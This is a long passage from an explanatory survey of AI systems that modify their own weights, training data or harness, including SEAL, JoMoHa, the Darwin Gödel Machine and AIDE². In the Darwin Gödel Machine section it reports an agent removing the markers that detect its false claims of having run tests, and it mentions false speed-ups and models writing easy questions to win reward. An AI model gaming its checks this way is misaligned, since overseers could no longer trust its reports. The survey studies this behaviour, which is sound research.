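The frequency of IncProb rose sharply soon after the start and fell near the end, when the learner had little left to learn. This is close to a direct answer to the sceptic, because self-modification became more common while it was helping the learner and less common afterwards. Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is hard to find out how far the learner used self-modification to get better at self-modification. They estimate that random search would have needed about 10<sup>17</sup> trials for the last function, a billion times as many as the learner needed. But random search would have had to start with the hardest function, so the comparison also reflects the benefit of practising on easier ones.

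In a harder task, two such learners shared a space of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. One had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then had to fetch a second key and open a second door to clear the way to the goal. The only rewards were 5 points for the learner that touched the goal and 3 for the other. At first they reached the goal only about once in 300,000 cycles. Across four simulations, the average trial was 60 times shorter after 130,000 trials. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, had failed at the same task.

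These results show that a reward can reinforce self-modification. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would happen unplanned, because the researchers wrote the IncProb instruction and put it where the learner would find it by chance. There is also little reason to expect the same method to work on a language model's source code, since random changes to a large program nearly always break it, while random changes to a few hundred probabilities are sometimes useful.

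### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Schmidhuber also proposed what he called self-referential neural networks, which could change their own weights. The original version had special outputs that let the network look up any of its weights by number and change it. There were few practical tests until Irie, Schlag and colleagues built a version that runs efficiently on current hardware, described in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022).

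The network is built around a grid of weights, $W$. At each step it turns an input $x_t$ into an answer $y_t$ and three other things, which are a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a learning rate $\beta_t$:

$$y_t,\,k_t,\,q_t,\,\beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

The function $\phi$ rescales a list of numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. The network then uses the key and the query to change the grid that produced them:

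$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(W_{t-1}\phi(q_t) - W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The key selects the part of the grid to change. The query retrieves the values that should go there, $\sigma$ turns the learning rate into a fraction between 0 and 1, and $\otimes$ spreads the change over the grid in proportion to the key. For example, suppose the key selects a single column containing a 2, and the query retrieves a 6 for that entry. With a fraction of 0.5, the entry becomes 4. Since the same grid produces the keys, queries and learning rates, each change also affects how the network makes the next one.

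Ordinary training sets only the starting values, $W_0$. The network changes itself as it works through a sequence, and the training program measures the errors in its answers. The program then traces those errors back through the changes and adjusts $W_0$ so that the network would make more useful changes next time. This method, gradient descent, makes credit assignment much easier than it is for code, because a slightly different weight change has a slightly different effect that calculus can work out, while altering one character of a program may stop it from running at all.

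Irie and colleagues tested networks of about a million weights on six simple video games at once, using levels that hadn't appeared in training. The self-modifying network averaged 20.0, and a version without self-modification averaged 15.3. When they erased the network's changes at regular intervals instead of at the end of each episode, the score fell to 16.1, so most of the benefit came from changes that lasted. This fits the theory that an edit has to persist long enough for its benefits to outweigh the resources used to make it.

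It is less clear that the network gains anything from changing how it changes itself. DeltaNet, another network in the comparison, uses one set of weights that stays fixed after training to rewrite a second set. It scored 18.6 on the games, against 20.0 for the self-referential network, but that gap is smaller than the variation between runs and test levels. The two were about equal on standard tests of learning to classify images from a few examples. The self-referential network did better when the images switched halfway from handwritten characters to photographs, classifying 53.3% of the photographs correctly against DeltaNet's 50.4%.

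The training set-up also erased the network's changes at the end of every episode, so this is a weak form of self-modification. The changes outlast a single answer, and in the image test they carried over from the characters to the photographs, but they don't accumulate from one episode to the next. Irie and colleagues also warn that the network's changes aren't guaranteed to preserve its training objective in the long run.

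Later work builds on the same idea. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the self-referential grid to learn a method for continual learning, in which a system takes in new material over time. The most prominent successor is Hope, a Google design that Behrouz and colleagues describe in *Nested Learning* (2025). One part of Hope rewrites itself with a complicated learning rule but can't store much. It passes its output to a second part, which has a simpler rule and can store much more in blocks of memory that update at different rates. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* calls Hope a proof of concept. Outsiders have had to rebuild Hope to study it because, according to *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million weights, no official code or weights exist.

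Stability is a recurring problem, because a network that changes its own learning rule can also make its next change far too large. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applied the self-modifying part of Hope to images and had to control the size of each step. *AutoHebb* (2026) includes a proof that the changeable weights of its self-modifying network eventually settle. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) replaces gradient descent with an evolutionary process in which networks produce altered copies of themselves.

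### When training reinforces a harmful change

A reward can also reinforce a self-modification that makes the learner worse. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) included an example called "whisky and gold" in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny test environments. An agent crosses a grid to reach gold worth 50 points and loses a point for each step. On the way it can drink whisky for 5 points, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9. From then on it moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold.

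Whether the agent learns to drink depends on the training algorithm. An on-policy algorithm evaluates an action by what follows when the agent keeps behaving as it actually does, including its random moves. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one way of behaving while the agent behaves in another. Q-learning, for instance, evaluates an action by what would follow if the agent made the best possible move at every later step.

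The researchers trained two versions of the same learner. The on-policy version learned to avoid the whisky. The off-policy version drank it and scored lower, because its estimate of future reward included the 5 points but was calculated as if it would walk straight to the gold afterwards. It made much the same mistake as the "ignorant" agent of Everitt and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning for language models is closer to the on-policy case, because it mostly uses the model's own recent outputs and the rewards they earned. But if the whisky took effect only in the next episode, and training scored each episode separately, even an on-policy learner would have no reason to avoid it.

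### A model that edited its own source code

Unlike these learners, the system built in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models* (Sheng and Padmanabhan, 2022) edited source code of the kind that engineers write, although the code was only a few lines long. The code defined a small language model by four main settings: the number of layers that read the input, the number that write the output, the width of certain layers, and the number of attention heads, units that relate different parts of a text to each other.

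They first trained the model on randomly generated examples of such code, each paired with a version in which one setting had changed at random. The model learned to produce valid edits, but nothing in the examples favoured good edits over bad ones. Then they gave it its own source code and had it generate eight new versions. The system built each version that ran without errors, trained it briefly on 1,024 examples, and kept the one with the lowest average error, or the original if none beat it. The version it kept then went through full training from the start, and the process repeated ten times.

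In one example edit, the layer width goes from 1,024 to 1,331. Later models tended to have lower error, but the system scored them on predicting random edits to code like their own. The scoring examples came from the same collection that trained the model, so this wasn't a test on held-out tasks. Larger networks often fit such data faster, and a simple program that tried random settings might have done as well. Sheng and Padmanabhan report no comparison with such a program for the self-editing experiment.

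They also used the method to design networks for classifying images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, rose from 20% to 70%, still well below the best results of the time. The first network had a single hidden layer of 16 units, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Performance depended heavily on how many candidates the system tried in each round.

That dependence makes sense, because the system used the test results from eight candidates to choose between edits, but not to train the model to propose better ones. Sheng and Padmanabhan suggested, as future work, training the code generator with feedback from a second model that judges its output. SEAL, a later system, did use the results of a language model's self-edits to train that model.

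## Experiments that train language models to revise their own weights or harness

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) is the most direct example so far of how to train a language model to modify itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built it at MIT and describe it in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model writes material for its own further training, a program trains a copy of the model on that material, and the model earns a reward if the copy then does better on a test.

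### One cycle of SEAL

The goal of the main experiment is to put the facts from a short passage into the model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The passages and questions come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The model is Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights.

The model reads a passage and, as instructed, lists its implications. If the passage reports that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 after ten years of work, one implication is that the digging began in about 1859. A training program then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and this list, which is called the self-edit. To save computation, the program leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, a technique called LoRA. The edited copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI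 model, grades the answers.

If $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\mathrm{SE}$ for the self-edit, fine-tuning produces the edited weights

$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE})$$

and the reward is binary:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ scores higher than } \theta \text{ on the test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program then updates the original model, not the copy. For self-edit $j$ on passage $C_i$, the update is

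$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\mathrm{SE}_{ij}\mid C_i)$$

This is the usual reinforcement learning update with $r$ in place of $\Psi$, so failed edits drop out of the sum. The update is then supervised fine-tuning on the edits that worked, a method called ReST<sup>EM</sup>.

In each of the experiment's two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits per passage for 50 passages. The program trained three copies of the model on each self-edit, to average out random variation, and kept the best self-edit for each passage. It then fine-tuned the model on the 50 it had kept.

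Zweiger and colleagues also tried two common reinforcement learning methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization, but dropped them because training was unstable, for reasons they don't establish. They note that, unusually, the reward for a self-edit depends on the weights it is applied to. A list of implications that helps the current model may not help a later version, so old rewards become outdated. SEAL therefore tests every self-edit on the current version of the model.

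That makes the reward slow to compute. Checking the answer to a maths problem can be a simple text comparison, but SEAL has to train and test a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit. One round requires 750 of these runs, which take about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips.

### How much the training helped

Before any editing, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model had written itself raised it to 39.7% before any reinforcement learning and to 47.0% after two rounds.

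The 7.3-point gain from 39.7% to 47.0% is the important result, because the procedure was otherwise the same. The model had learned to write better self-edits from the measured effects of earlier ones. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. The test had 974 questions, so SEAL's 0.7-point lead could easily be chance, but it is still impressive that a model with 7 billion weights could match GPT-4.1 at this task.

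Some of the improvement may come from longer self-edits. In the example that Zweiger and colleagues print, later self-edits are more detailed, and asking for longer ones also helped. But reinforcement added a similar amount when the prompt already asked for longer self-edits, so length can't explain all of the improvement.

Their other experiment used puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver sees a few grids before and after some transformation and has to apply it to a new grid. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose from a menu of ways to make more training examples from the given ones, such as rotating or flipping the grids, rather than writing its own. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which tokens to train on. Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, then tested five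 self-edits on each of eight new puzzles.

Of those 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) produced a copy that solved its puzzle, compared with 20% without the practice. Without any editing, the model solved no puzzles. Settings chosen by human experts solved every puzzle, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The experts used the same settings for every puzzle, so the model may have learned one good default rather than how to suit the settings to each puzzle.

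### Which part of this is self-modification

SEAL's model controls less than the name suggests. MIT News reported that it can select its training data, its learning rate and how many iterations to train for. It had all these choices only in the puzzle experiment, and even there it chose the data from a menu. In the passage experiment the researchers picked the settings by trial, and the model wrote only the data. In both, people wrote the optimiser, the program that calculates how each weight should change. (*Recursive Self-Editing* is an exception to this division of labour: in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) the model writes a program that constructs the weight change directly.)

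Most of the edits don't last, either, because during training the program tests each edited copy on one passage or puzzle and then goes back to the original. The outer loop's update persists and makes the model better at writing self-edits. Zhou and colleagues describe SEAL as two connected learning processes, one that updates the model with the material it generates and one that improves how it generates that material.

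The model also never decides whether to edit itself, because the program prompts it for a self-edit every time. The sceptic's problem, that the action never occurs, therefore doesn't arise. SEAL shows that training can reward good self-edits, but not that a model would start editing itself unprompted or learn when an edit is worthwhile. Zweiger and colleagues suggest future work in which a model might learn when to update its weights, perhaps while solving a problem.

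To test edits that persist, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages, kept every edit, and retested it on all the earlier passages after each one. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell (catastrophic forgetting), although the model didn't collapse. This is to be expected, because the reward measures the benefit for one passage but not any damage to the model's other knowledge. They propose a reward that subtracts points for lost knowledge, which might help but would need even more testing per edit. A researcher quoted in MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* calls fully deployed self-adapting models "still far off".

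### Letting the model decide how to teach itself

People also decided what kind of self-edit SEAL's model should write. They gave it a template, "List the implications", and the model only filled it in. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model write the template too, along with the main training settings. They used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, because earlier Qwen models often failed to produce usable templates.

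In each round, the model wrote five templates and used each one three times on each of 50 passages, producing 750 self-edits to test. The training then reinforced both the templates that worked and the material the model had written with them. In one version, the model could store what it learned only in its weights. In another, the program also kept an archive of past templates with their scores and showed the model the two best and the two worst. The archive started with four templates that people had written for SEAL.

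Cheong and colleagues compared both versions with two human-written templates, the one that asks for implications and one that asks the model to rewrite the passage in several ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 passages that the training didn't use. The margins of error are mostly about three percentage points.

| Template | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
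|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, "Rewrite" | 50.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 40.7 |
| Human-written, "Implications" | 20.3 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Model-written, no archive | 26.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| Model-written, with archive | 4.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 36.5 |

Without the archive, four rounds of reinforcement raised the score by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The model had converged on templates for metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. One template gives the example "X is like a gear in a machine", which seems poorly suited to memorising facts for a quiz.

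With the archive, the model did very badly at first because it chose a learning rate far too high. Two similar failures then entered the archive as the worst examples, and the model switched to safer settings. Its best score was 45.1%, clearly better than the "Implications" template but below the 50.3% that "Rewrite" had reached before any training. Its best templates combined paraphrases with implications, much like the human-written ones it had seen, and none replaced the top two in the archive. So most of the recovery probably came from the good examples in the prompt.

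Both versions also stopped exploring. When one template did slightly better than the others, it supplied most of the winning examples, and fine-tuning on those made it more common in the next round. The similarity between the five templates in a round, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Cheong and colleagues conclude that such a system may need an explicit reward for novelty.

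The top line of the table is the most surprising, because training made the best template steadily worse. The model's rewrites became shorter over the rounds, and Cheong and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement favoured brief, safe versions that left out facts. Their experiment differed from SEAL in that they left the original passage out of the training data, kept two winners per passage instead of one, and used a model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. But it shows that a model can get worse at writing self-edits even when each self-edit it is trained on has passed a test.

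### Writing a better harness and making use of it

Some systems improve a harness without a training run by searching for better text. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the model fixed and accepts harness edits that raise test scores. *Meta-TTL* (2026) compares rewritten versions of the instructions that guide an agent's self-improvement by their scores on validation tasks. To train a model to edit harnesses, a developer also has to work out which model caused a rise in score, since one model may write the harness and another may use it.

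In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the job of updating a harness from the job of using it, without training any models. After each batch of tasks, one model read the batch's records and updated the stored instructions, and another model used them on the next batch. They tried seven models for updating the instructions and six for using them, on tests of software repair, tool use and mixed practical skills.

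The choice of model to write the updates made little difference. The average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any test. On the skills test, the smallest writer, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, against 2.3 for Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the user kept forgetting to filter some records, and both writers fixed the problem by writing instructions with the same steps.

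Which model used the updates mattered much more. On software repair, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. On the skills test, Qwen3-32B opened at least one set of stored instructions in only 25% of its attempts, against 96% for Opus. When it opened them, it followed them only 14% of the time, against 76% for Opus. Lin and colleagues think strong models gain less because they already score near the maximum. That seems plausible for software repair, where Opus began at 74%, but less so for the skills test, where it began at 26% and gained only 5.8 points.

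They recommend training agents to find and follow the instructions in their harness. An ordinary reward for finishing tasks could teach them to do this, provided the harness contains useful instructions during training. They don't test whether a writer trained on the results of its own updates would do better than an untrained one.

### Training the writer and the user together

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, did train such a writer. Their system has two models of about 9 billion weights each. The Engineer reads feedback from earlier attempts and writes a harness, in the form of a program that guides the other model, the Solver, through a task. If the program is invalid, the Solver falls back on a basic harness. Both models then receive the same reward $R$ for the outcome, so they share the objective

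$$J(\theta_E,\theta_S) = \mathbb{E}[R]$$

where $\theta_E$ and $\theta_S$ are their weights. The training program reinforces each model only for the text that it produced itself.

Two earlier systems each trained part of this arrangement. Harness-R1 used reinforcement learning to train an Engineer while keeping the Solver fixed. WHALE alternated small updates to a Solver with a search for better harnesses, but the harnesses came from an outside model that never learned from the results.

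Wu and colleagues tried alternating between training the Solver and training the Engineer on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning a sponge and putting it on a cart. The success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

To find out why, they ran one saved harness with the Solver from before and after the drop to 48.5%. Success fell from 78.5% to 31.0% with this harness, and from 82.5% to 48.0% with no learned harness. So the Solver itself had lost 34.5 points, and the same harness that had lowered its success rate by 4 points before the drop lowered it by 17 points afterward.

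The sponge task shows how a harness can do this. The later Solver could finish the task in 14 turns on its own. Under the old harness, it also cleaned the sponge, but a bug made the harness's program look for the completed action in the wrong place. The program kept telling the Solver to find and clean the sponge until the attempt ran out of turns. The earlier Solver had succeeded under the same harness.

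The Solver also got worse on its own, which is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had learned from attempts in which a mismatched harness misled it, and their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it separately.

JoMoHa updates both models from the same attempts and adds four measures to keep them compatible. Three of these change how the training program judges an attempt:

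- Each model has a critic, a network that predicts how much reward to expect, so that training can compare the result with the prediction. The critic receives information about the conditions the two models are working under, including how far training has progressed.
- The program rescales each critic's targets separately, because the Engineer writes one program while the Solver acts over many turns.
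- An attempt counts for up to twice as much, or as little as half, depending on how likely the partner's current version would be to do what it did in that attempt.

The remaining measure is to train the Solver alone for one round after every two rounds in which both models learn, so that it can adapt to the Engineer's latest programs.

Wu and colleagues tested the result on ALFWorld, WebShop (where an agent shops for products that match a description) and DBBench (where it works with databases). The table gives success rates in percent.

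| System | ALFWorld | WebShop | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Solver, default harness | 40.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 |
| Untrained Solver, harness edited by GPT-5.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 64.0 |
| Harness-R1 with a fine-tuned Solver | 84.0 | 43.0 | 65.7 |
| WHALE | 80.5 | 43.4 | 65.3 |
| JoMoHa | 97.0 | 45.8 | 68.0 |

JoMoHa's only large gain is on ALFWorld, where it leads by 13 points. Its lead on the other two tests is two or three points, which could be chance even if each test had 500 tasks. The ALFWorld comparison isn't perfectly even, because the scores for the separate kinds of household task are arithmetically consistent only if JoMoHa and WHALE faced 200 tasks and the figures copied from Harness-R1 came from 500. That difference is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap, but it makes the gap's exact size less certain.

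The jump from 40.6% to 97.0% also overstates the effect of joint training, because JoMoHa's models had already been fine-tuned on agent tasks. In control runs on ALFWorld, training only the Solver, with no learned harness, reached 89.5%, and training only the Engineer reached 80.5%. Training both without the four measures reached 88.5%, no better than training the Solver alone. Each measure added three or four points by itself, and all four together brought the score to 97.0%.

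In another control, Wu and colleagues trained the Solver while an untrained Engineer kept writing new harnesses. This system finished at 90.5%, so rewarding the Engineer for the results of its programs seems to add about six points. They also tested the final Solver with different harnesses. It scored 91.5% with no learned harness, 92.5% with a program from the untrained Engineer and 96.5% with one from the trained Engineer. The difference between the two Engineers' programs is eight of the 200 tasks.

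This fits reasonably well with Lin and colleagues' findings. Untrained writers differ little, and even GPT-5.5 helped the untrained Solver only slightly on ALFWorld. A writer that learns from the effects of its own harnesses can do better, but most of the performance still comes from the model that does the tasks.

Wu and colleagues call JoMoHa recursive self-improvement. The system as a whole changes its own harness and learns to do this better, but neither model edits itself. The Engineer writes the Solver's harness and has no control over its own weights or the training code. After training, Wu and colleagues pick one saved harness and one saved Solver and freeze both, so the changes stop before anyone uses the system.

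### The data these systems learn from

All these training loops produce the kind of data the sceptic said was missing. Each record has a context, a self-edit and the edit's measured effect.

| Experiment | Context | Self-edit | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, passages | A passage | Statements to train on | The edited copy's accuracy on questions about the passage |
| SEAL, puzzles | A few solved examples | A choice of data and training settings | Whether the edited copy solves a new example |
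| Model-written templates | A passage and, in one version, past templates with their scores | A template, training settings and the data written with them | Change in accuracy on questions about the passage |
| JoMoHa's Engineer | Feedback from earlier attempts | A harness program | Whether the Solver completes the task |

These experiments used very few attempts by the standards of language model training. SEAL's passage experiment tested 250 self-edits per round and trained on 50 of them, and its puzzle experiment tested 165 in total. JoMoHa ran eight attempts in each of 144 rounds on ALFWorld, and the Engineer learned in two thirds of those rounds, from about 770 attempts in total. So few attempts were enough because the models could already write sensible text and code.

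These records could not have come from the internet, because measuring the edit's effect requires applying it to a particular model and running the test. The effect also changes as the model changes, so the loop has to keep running to produce new records.

Someone also has to supply the test. SEAL's passages came with questions and answers, which most text doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. That would make much more text usable for training, but it would also let the model earn rewards by writing easy questions. A surrogate reward, which predicts the effect of an edit without running it, could reduce the computation needed, but its developers would still have to run some of the edits to check the predictions.

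## Experiments that select agents by test score after they rewrite their own program

A developer can also improve a self-modifying agent without training the language model inside its harness. The agent edits a copy of the harness, a test program runs the new version on a set of tasks, and the score determines whether later versions build on it. The method suits coding agents especially well because a harness is a collection of program files, and changing it is the same sort of work these agents already do on other software.

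Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the best-known system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). They named it after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the DGM tests its changes instead of proving that they will help.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent was a Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It had a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files, which could only show or replace a whole file at a time. From there, each round has five steps:

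1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive, with a probability roughly proportional to the agent's score and inversely proportional to the number of children it already has. By this rule, it picks an agent with a score of 30% and one child about three times as often as an agent with a score of 50% and five children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one feature to add. The proposal becomes a task description, like the ones in the test.
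3. **Change the code.** The parent carries out this task on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test in stages.** The child attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two so far goes on to another 140.
5. **Update the archive.** The program adds every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, and discards the rest.

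The archive keeps weak versions because some of them lead to strong ones. Two ancestors of the main experiment's best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage at round 4.

People wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents have no control over these rules. The agents also don't decide whether to modify themselves, because the program prompts them to do so in every round.

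### What changed and how much it helped

The first agent solved 20.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The agents made fairly ordinary engineering changes. They altered the edit tool so it could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. They also made the harness attempt a task several times, include earlier attempts in the prompt for later ones, and use a model to pick the best solution.

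Much of the gain probably came from fixing a weak initial harness. In that harness, a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved only 19.0% of the tasks, no more than the older model had, but it solved 59.5% in the improved harness. The initial harness therefore limited both models. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept it simple so that improvements would be easy to see. The best DGM agent did about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best closed-source ones.

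The agent from the SWE-bench experiment also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the first agent, although that experiment did not use Polyglot to select agents. The agent from the Polyglot experiment gained much less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

Two comparisons show which parts of the design mattered. In one, the first agent made all the edits. This version scored 39.0% on SWE-bench, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese article that compares several self-improving systems. Nearly two thirds of the full system's 30-point gain therefore didn't depend on improved agents doing the editing, and letting them do it added the other 11 points. In the other comparison, the program kept no archive and always edited the latest working version. This also did worse than the full system, because a bad edit left a weaker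 agent to make all the later ones.

The DGM is expensive because it has to test every child. Testing 80 children on 60 tasks each would take 4,800 attempts at software problems, plus another 140 for each of the strongest children. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report that the model calls cost a significant amount.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the research, also describes an attempt to use the method to reduce false claims by the model, such as saying that it had run a test when it hadn't. One version of the agent removed the markers used to detect these claims. This reward hacking was possible because the agent could edit code that the scoring relied on. Someone other than the agent can also tamper with the test. Roesner and Kohno (2026) demonstrated in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*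 that a corrupted benchmark can corrupt the agents selected on it.

### How many tasks it takes to detect an improvement

Even an honest test score includes some luck. If two versions have true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each attempts $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If two versions are each tested on 200 tasks and solve about half of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% is more than six standard errors, so luck in testing can't explain it. The 11-point gap between the full DGM and the one with a fixed editor is only about 2.2 standard errors, if both scores come from 200 tasks. That is reasonable evidence that recursion helped, but the search is also random, so another two-week run might find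 a better or worse agent.

Individual edits are much harder to judge. A 2-point gain equals two standard errors only if the standard error is 1 point, which requires

$$n = \frac{0.25+0.25}{0.01^2} = 5{,}000$$

tasks for each version. SWE-bench Verified has 500. Even with 5,000 tasks, an edit with a true gain of 2 points would reach the two-standard-error mark only about half the time.

In the Polyglot experiment, the DGM selected its best agent using a small test of 50 tasks. That agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent had scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been easier. The selected agent was better than the first, but the gap between its two scores probably came from luck or from edits that suited those 50 tasks in particular.

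Testing both versions on the same tasks helps a great deal, because some tasks are easy for both versions and others are too hard for both. These tell the developer nothing about which version is better, and a paired comparison removes them. If the new version alone solves a share $b$ of the tasks and the old version alone solves a share $c$, the gain is $b-c$ and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

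Suppose the new version alone solves 8.5% of the tasks, the old one alone solves 6.5%, and they have the same result on the other 85%. The gain is again 2 points, but about 1,500 tasks are now enough for a standard error of 1 point. The more often the two versions have the same result, the fewer tasks the comparison needs. However, a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with no change to the harness, which limits how often the results can match. Repeating each task several times reduces this part of the noise.

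A search can make progress without measuring each edit so precisely. If better versions have even a slightly higher chance of becoming parents, their descendants should gradually outnumber the others. Picking a worse version as a parent wastes some time but removes nothing from the archive. Noise in the test scores mostly slows the search and inflates the final score.

### Better guides to which version to build on

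Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison built the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) at about the same time as the DGM. Like the DGM, SICA is a single agent that solves coding problems and rewrites its own code. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a hill-climbing method that goes from one improvement to the next, whereas the DGM also explores from weaker versions.

Both systems use an agent's own score to judge how promising it is as a parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this score is a poor guide to how good the agent's descendants become, with a correlation of 0.27 to 0.44 depending on the system and the benchmark. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, and this measure had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.78.

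For example, agent A might have solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 20 of 80, while agent B has solved 10 of 20 and its descendants 48 of 80. A has the better score, but B's clade has solved 58% of its tasks and A's only 32%, so HGM would usually create the next version from B. HGM draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that fits the results so far, then picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agent still has a chance of being picked. HGM also runs one test at a time and adds new versions only as the number of tests grows, instead of giving every new version the same set of tests.

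On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM solved 34 (56.7%), the DGM 32 (53.3%) and SICA 30 (50.0%), although SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. HGM's two-task lead over the DGM could easily be due to chance. Its more convincing advantage is that it used less than half of the DGM's computing time.

A search can also get more information from tests it has already run. The DGM and HGM base each edit on one failed attempt at one task, and use the rest of the archive only to choose a parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a second record to compare with the failure, either its own attempt at a different task or another agent's attempt at the same task.

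Suppose a task depends on ten features of the harness and one of them is broken. After a single failure, the agent knows only that the fault is in one of the ten. If it also failed a second task that shares only two of those features, and the same fault caused both failures, it can narrow the possibilities to those two. Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model of this kind to prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely. The proof assumes that the comparisons are sound, and their simulations take the size of the advantage as an input, so neither can show how much a real agent gains.

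In one set of experiments, edits to the harness raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the same harness. This shows that the harness works with more than one model, but a harness specialised for Polyglot's tasks could also transfer between models.

In *HyperAgents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to a different limit. People wrote the procedure for improving the agent, and the agent can't change it. Their system puts the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements in one program, and the agent can edit all of it. This should matter most outside programming. A coding agent that gets better at its job should also get better at editing itself, but there is no reason to expect the same of an agent that learns to grade essays.

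AIDE², which the startup Weco released in July 2026, has an outer agent that rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent does research tasks, such as improving machine learning programs and speeding up code for graphics chips. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that Weco calls it the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. The system ran unsupervised for 100 rounds over eight days. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, it rejected about 90% of the proposals and produced seven successively better versions. On three benchmarks not used in the search, it beat a version that engineers had tuned by hand for two years. These are Weco's own results, and independent replication is still limited.

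Weco took more precautions against reward hacking than the DGM's designers did. An early version of AIDE² had produced many false speed-ups on the graphics tasks. The agent could see a public score, but a private one determined which versions survived. Each round also had a fixed computing budget, so a version couldn't gain an advantage by using more computation.

Weco also used a later version of the agent as the outer agent, to test whether an improved agent was better at making improvements. The later version improved the inner agent faster, but the best result was no higher. Weco therefore claims to have reached only the first level on its own scale of recursive self-improvement, where the process is more economical than engineering by hand. It does not claim the second level, where the improved agent is also better at making improvements.

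### When a modified agent is safe to adopt

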